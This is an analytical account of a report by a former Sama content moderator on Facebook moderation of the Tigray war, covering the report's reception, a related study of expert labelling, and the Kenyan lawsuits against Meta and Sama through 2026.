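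Arsema Araya had been in Nairobi for about two weeks when a friend told her that a company wanted Amharic and Tigrinya speakers. Since fleeing Mekelle, she had not known where her parents were, and she could still hear jets in her head. She prayed to get the job. Sama tested and interviewed her, but she says nobody warned her that the work could endanger her health. One moderator interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues suggested screening applicants for earlier trauma. Screening might have protected Arsema, but it would have denied refugees like her an income and left Sama with even fewer people who could read Tigrinya.

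Sama had few moderators who spoke Ethiopian languages. Gebrekidan counts 14 Amharic speakers and about 20 Oromo speakers among the recruits of 2019, and half of the Oromo speakers were Kenyan. Sama hired eight Tigrinya speakers in March 2021, then another twelve and one Eritrean in 2022. Gebrekidan joined at about the same time as the first eight, so she was well placed to count them. But she describes March 2021 as a year after the war started, when it was only four months after. By her account, Nairobi still had no Tigrinya team for the first four months of the war. If the eight each worked five shifts a week, spread evenly over four shifts a day, there would be fewer than two of them per shift on average.

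### One market for both sides

Sama managed its Amharic and Tigrinya speakers as a single market of about 38 people, drawn from both sides of the war. Every two weeks they met to discuss posts they had judged differently. Gebrekidan calls these meetings "another war zone" and says managers could not resolve some disputes over hate speech. The supervisors were mostly Kenyan, so they probably could not read the posts.

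Combining the teams was defensible, because people who have been the target of an insult may recognise it sooner than others. Gebrekidan accuses some moderators of bias in applying the rules, but she doesn't give an example of a disputed post or the other side's reasons.

Meta also had trouble applying its rules to Ethiopia. In December 2021 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its decisions, ruled on a post that Meta had removed and then restored after the user appealed. The Board told Meta to remove the post again and to say in its rules that unverified rumours are more dangerous in wartime.

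### Moderators' decisions as training data

Gebrekidan writes that the Ethiopian team's work also helped to train Facebook's automatic moderation. Such systems learn from posts that moderators have labelled, for example as hate speech. With enough examples, the software can estimate whether a new post breaks the same rule, and the platform can then remove the post or send it to a person. According to Gebrekidan, the software did little in Ethiopian languages at the time because it could not recognise the terms people used, so moderators had to label posts as well as remove them.

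She could see the labelling but not what Meta did with it, and she cites no document. But her claim is plausible, because Abdelkadir and colleagues also describe moderators producing training data for automated systems. If she is right, a moderator's mistake could have effects after the ticket is closed, because software trained on wrong labels tends to repeat the error.

### Seven experts and 340 posts

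Gebrekidan also co-authored *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, a study of posts about the Tigray war presented at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. It includes examples of what moderators could disagree about. Seven people who knew the conflict well, including journalists, activists and a former content moderator, spent four months labelling 340 posts, which the researchers had drawn from 5.5 million collected by keyword from Twitter (now X).

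Iyer (2025) explains in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* that the seven worked from a rulebook based on X's policies. They disagreed at first on 71 percent of the posts. After five meetings to discuss their differences, they still disagreed on 40 percent.

Some disagreements arose because one person knew something another did not. allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* describes an Amharic post that translates as "Clean the cockroaches". A reader had to know that the government and its allies called Tigrayans "cockroaches" to recognise the post as a call to violence. An expert who had been in Tigray during the blackout missed it, while one who lived abroad and had been archiving hateful posts spotted it quickly.

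The meaning of other words depended on who used them. "Woyane" means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but Eritreans use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), a political party. Government supporters used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026), by the study's lead author, notes that the target can determine whether a post stays up, since platforms may protect an ethnic group from attacks that they allow on a party.

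The experts spent at most an hour a week labelling 55 posts, or about 65 seconds per post, not much longer than Sama's 50-second limit. Their main advantages were a light workload and the discussion afterwards. When the researchers tried settling disagreements by majority vote instead, 51 percent of the labels changed. Fifteen commercial moderators also told the researchers that their outsourcing firm relied on such votes. Iyer says the larger ethnic group always wins these votes. Gebrekidan does not say whether Sama held votes, but if it did, the Amharic speakers would have had the advantage in 2021.

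The study is relevant to the expertise that moderators need, but it used posts from X and so does not measure Sama's accuracy. Agreement also does not prove that a label is right, because one persuasive person can win over the rest. Still, the results support Gebrekidan's view that moderating a war takes more than a few people who speak the language, and they cast doubt on Sama's 90 percent accuracy target. If experts who had time to talk still disagreed on 40 percent of such posts, a moderator's score on similar tickets must have depended heavily on who checked them.

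### The Meareg case

Gebrekidan cites the killing of Meareg Amare as an example of what hate speech on Facebook could lead to. Meareg was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the TPLF. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

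His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war. The case is separate from the moderators' employment lawsuits. Gebrekidan does not claim that anyone at Sama reviewed the posts about Meareg.

The Nairobi centre nevertheless matters to the case, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service required users to sue in the United States. The High Court ruled that it could hear the case because Facebook's content was still under review in Nairobi when the petitioners sued. The petitioners have since asked to add new evidence. Meta opposes the request, and the court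 set a hearing on it for 12 November 2026.

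## Publication, reception and the court cases, 2024 to 2026

### The launch

The Data Workers' Inquiry published its first works on 8 July 2024 and presented them at an online event. Fifteen data workers from four continents had produced reports, documentaries, podcasts, comics and zines. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, promoted the launch on social media and promised to highlight each researcher during the week. She started with two, including Gebrekidan, whose report she called "heartbreaking".

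Gebrekidan spoke at the event, and Rand and Hendrix (2024) included part of her talk in *Data Workers, In Their Own Voices*, a Tech Policy Press podcast episode. She said her report "delves into the lives of the Tigray content moderators". In the same episode, Miceli described it as a prime example of someone fleeing a war and then having to moderate content from that war. The war is a large part of the report, but only four of the 14 people Gebrekidan quotes worked on the Ethiopian market. Listeners could easily have missed that most of the interviewees came from other countries.

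The programme for a later series of online talks listed Gebrekidan as a speaker on the training that data workers need (9 September) and on moderators' mental health (23 September).

The report appeared under the project's open licence. Its web page carries a content warning for subjects including addiction, eating disorders, suicide, self-harm and child sexual abuse. In September 2024, two months after the launch, the organisers issued an accessible edition that still incorrectly gives Meta's revenue as $2.5 billion a day.

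### What Gebrekidan asked for

Gebrekidan's key demands on the report's web page are for new policy on content moderation and data work, and for technology companies such as Meta to be held accountable for the trauma they have caused. In the conclusion she adds that Meta should improve working conditions and hire professional psychiatrists, which she calls "the bare minimum". She expects platforms to keep using human moderators and does not ask them to stop, but she wants applicants to know what the job involves.

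These demands are broad. Gebrekidan does not name a law that Kenya should pass, an authority that should enforce it or a limit on how long anyone should look at violent material. Workplace psychiatrists would also come too late for the people she interviewed, who had all left. Anteneh Yegezu, the engineering graduate, is more specific in his interview and demands that Meta pay for his therapy.

In her article for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Berhane argues that timely treatment at work could have resolved most of the moderators' problems. This is plausible, but she offers no evidence for it, and the TaskUs study of resilience training is not enough to determine whether she is right.

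She later wrote a more detailed proposal, *Imagining a Safer Future for Content Moderators*, with Nuredin Abdelkadir, lead author of the survey of African moderators. The proposal describes an office where each desk has a button for immediate help and moderators can have therapy in their own language. Software would sort posts by type and severity, then assign them according to how long each moderator had been on shift, what they had seen recently and how ready they were for more.

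The essay is openly speculative and does not discuss costs. Spreading the worst posts among moderators also requires enough moderators. Sama had only eight for Tigrinya in 2021, so better software could have helped them little unless Sama had also hired more people.

### Press and policy attention

A week after the launch, People of Color in Tech's *New Data Workers' Inquiry Sheds Light On Tech Industry Exploitation* (2024) devoted most of its coverage to Gebrekidan. The article repeated her account of the training and the wellness breaks, quoted two of her interviewees and included no response from Meta or Sama. It also miscopied Ava Theodore's complaint that Sama had cut wellness breaks in retaliation for the TIME investigation, printing "retention" for "retaliation".

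Other coverage was about the project as a whole. On launch day, the German news site netzpolitik.org published *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, Dachwitz's interview with Miceli. Miceli praised the report on Meta's moderators as one of several good examples but did not name Gebrekidan. She also said that most data workers are paid by the task rather than for their time. That is true of many platform workers, but Sama's moderators had monthly salaries, so readers who know the Inquiry only from such interviews could misunderstand what Gebrekidan found.

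Some of her mistakes have spread to other publications. Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* draws on accounts from the Inquiry and repeats her incorrect figure of $2.5 billion a day.

Policy writers have mostly cited the Inquiry rather than Gebrekidan's report. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Du and Okolo (2025), mentions the Inquiry as an example of research that documents workers' concerns, but does not mention the report. It recommends mental health support and the option of reassignment from harmful tasks. *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, a student policy report by Brailsford from the University of Edinburgh, cites Gebrekidan's report by name, alongside Perrigo's investigation. In academic research, Gebrekidan has been more visible as a co-author of the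 later studies of moderators and of posts about the Tigray war than as the author of this report.

Neither Meta nor Sama appears to have replied publicly to her report, but they had already rejected many of the same allegations in the press and in court. No published criticism of the report has been found.

### After the television programme

Gebrekidan reached a much larger audience in November 2024, when the American television programme 60 Minutes featured her in a story about AI work in Kenya. The broadcast covered data work in general, including labelling for AI companies, rather than her report. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions*, Sama told the programme that its pay was fair for the region.

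She described the response to the programme in an article for Bot Populi, a website on technology and society. The article is dated 29 April, almost certainly in 2025, since she says the programme had aired four months earlier. Family and friends sent messages of support, but most of her calls came from people asking where they could apply for such a job. "Did they not hear what we said?" she writes. She blames unemployment, which she puts at 40 percent in Africa.

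She wrote the report partly to warn people who were considering the work. The callers had watched television rather than read the report, but their reaction suggests that a warning has little effect on people who badly need a wage.

She also writes in the article that she has received a diagnosis herself, but does not say who made it. Her demands are somewhat broader than before. She asks for fair pay as well as mental health care, and calls on African governments as well as technology companies to protect data workers. Her own research could not support some of her claims, such as that every major technology company operates in the same way.

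### Motaung's lawsuit

Both employment lawsuits against Meta and Sama began before Gebrekidan published anything about her work. Daniel Motaung, whom Sama had dismissed after the 2019 petition, filed the first in May 2022. He alleges human trafficking, forced labour, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union-busting. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the trafficking claim concerns workers whom Sama allegedly brought in from Kenya and other parts of Africa under false pretences. Motaung bases the forced labour claim on job adverts that he says were misleading and gave no warning of what the work involved. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

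A month after Motaung sued, lawyers for the companies asked the court to stop him from speaking publicly about the case, arguing that his statements could prejudice it. About 80 non-profit organisations supported him, according to *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, an overview by Nothias, a researcher at New York University.

Meta also argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. Motaung's lawyers pointed out that Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue from them. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. Meta challenged the ruling, and almost a year passed before Gakeri gave Motaung permission to serve court papers on the company abroad.

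### The moderators' lawsuit

The redundancies led to the second suit in March 2023. It began with 43 petitioners, including Gebrekidan, and grew to about 185. They say that Meta and Sama made them redundant in retaliation for organising, and that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* reports that none of the former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview.

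The same page dates the founding of Africa's first content moderators' union to May 2023, four months after Sama announced the redundancies, so the companies cannot have closed the centre in response to the union itself. The petitioners' claim, however, is about earlier complaints and attempts to organise, which had been going on since 2019.

The moderators won several early rulings. In March 2023 the court suspended the redundancies, and in April it ruled that it could hear the case. On 2 June, Judge Byram Ongaya called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did their work in its software. His orders were interim, made before a trial, and the Court of Appeal later overturned the one on psychiatric care. Foxglove, a British group that supports both lawsuits, overstated the ruling in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023),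 which concluded that Facebook was now legally responsible for these workers. Who employed the moderators is still contested.

In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation, which was supposed to take 21 days and was led by Kenya's former chief justice Willy Mutunga and a labour ministry official. The talks collapsed in October, according to eNCA, a South African broadcaster. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused Meta and Sama of "buying time and not being genuine". The moderators said the companies had made little attempt to address their main complaints. Both explanations come from the moderators' side, and the talks were confidential.

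The moderators then asked the court to find Meta in contempt of its earlier orders, but the court refused in December 2023. SowetanLIVE's *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports that Justice Nduma Nderi gave the moderators 45 days to amend their contempt petition and said the main case would have priority if the parties did not settle.

### What the appeal decided

On 20 September 2024, two months after Gebrekidan's report came out, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims, allowing both employment suits to proceed. Meta had argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply beyond the country's borders, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. The appeal judges held that the employment court could hear a case about the threatened dismissal of workers in Nairobi.

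Jurisdiction means only that a court has the power to decide a case. The moderators still have to prove that Meta was legally their employer or otherwise responsible for them, that the redundancies were unlawful, and that the companies failed in their duty to protect the moderators' health. Meta lost the argument about where the moderators could sue, but it can still deny that it employed them.

The companies also deny the other claims. Sama has said that it always followed Kenyan law and provided mental health services. Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that Meta, Sama and Majorel all maintain that the workplace had professionals to look after moderators' mental health.

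It is unclear how much money the moderators want. Musambi (2024), in the Associated Press story *Kenya*, says the 185 moderators want $1.6 billion, which would be about $8.6 million each. But Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of the fund that the petitioners want in the separate hate-speech case over the Tigray war. The Associated Press may have confused the two cases. Nothias also mixes them up, putting the name of the moderators' case, *Arendse*, above the section on hate speech.

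### Waiting for a trial

After the appeal, the case returned to the employment court. Nderi was due to rule in both suits on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date. The petitioners called this a setback, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April the court ordered people who had sworn affidavits for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities to appear for cross-examination, because their statements were disputed. By then the court had combined the 2022 and 2023 petitions. Mutemi said the April decision allowed hearings on the substance of the claims to go ahead.

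Many of the disagreements between Gebrekidan and Sama rest on sworn statements that nobody has tested in cross-examination. Lawyers could ask Sama's witnesses who set the handling time, how often managers refused wellness breaks and whether counsellors passed on what moderators told them. The moderators' evidence would face the same scrutiny. No judgment on liability had been reported by early December 2026.

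### Sama after Facebook moderation

Sama stopped moderating Facebook in 2023 but kept working for Meta. On 16 April 2026 it announced that it would make 1,108 people redundant in Nairobi, more than four times as many as in 2023. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) says Meta had ended a major contract and Sama had tried unsuccessfully to keep the work. Annepeace Alwala, who runs Sama's Kenyan operation, said changes to client programmes were normal in the industry.

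Thirty former workers sued Meta and Sama that summer, as Muthoni reported on 3 August. The work they describe is mostly AI data work, although the headline calls them moderators. They labelled, transcribed and assessed images, audio and video, including recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, to train AI systems. This differs from moderating Facebook, though moderators' decisions may also have served as training data.

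One worker, called MAE in the court papers, says that on his first day he received only sexual material, which was not in his job description. He alleges that the work included sexual and violent content involving children and that he had no support. He says that when information about the smart-glasses project leaked, Sama threatened staff over confidentiality and then made them redundant. He lost his job on 30 April. Sama attributes the redundancies to the end of Meta's contract. Both explanations could be true if Meta ended the contract because of the leak, but the workers would have to prove that it did.

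One document in the court file shows the workers on a seven-hour day, with 46 minutes for breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. If they received the well-being time every day, it came to 140 minutes over five days, compared with the 40 minutes a week that Gebrekidan says moderators were due. This suggests that Sama's later provision was more generous on paper. However, another document shows the working day rising to eight hours and 26 minutes from 14 January 2026, with the break cut to half an hour.

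The workers want the court to declare their non-disclosure agreements void and award them 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each. That works out to 36 claimants rather than 30, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the group has grown.

Like the Facebook moderators, they say that disturbing material harmed them, that support was inadequate and that they lost their jobs after complaints became public. But the 2026 suit concerns different tasks and mostly different years, so it cannot confirm Gebrekidan's account of moderation work.

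### The call for regulation

In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that focuses on Africa's technology sector, published a statement titled *How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour*. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the statement called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing. The Lab argues that workers now have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their labour avoids responsibility. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa, 2026), published the same month, reports that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability over their conditions.

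Gebrekidan had asked for accountability and new policy two years earlier. But moderators had been making similar demands in court since 2022, so the resemblance is not evidence that her report influenced the Lab. Stricter rules may be hard to obtain because the Kenyan government wants more outsourcing jobs. Gathimba argues that this has led the government, in effect, to take Meta's side.
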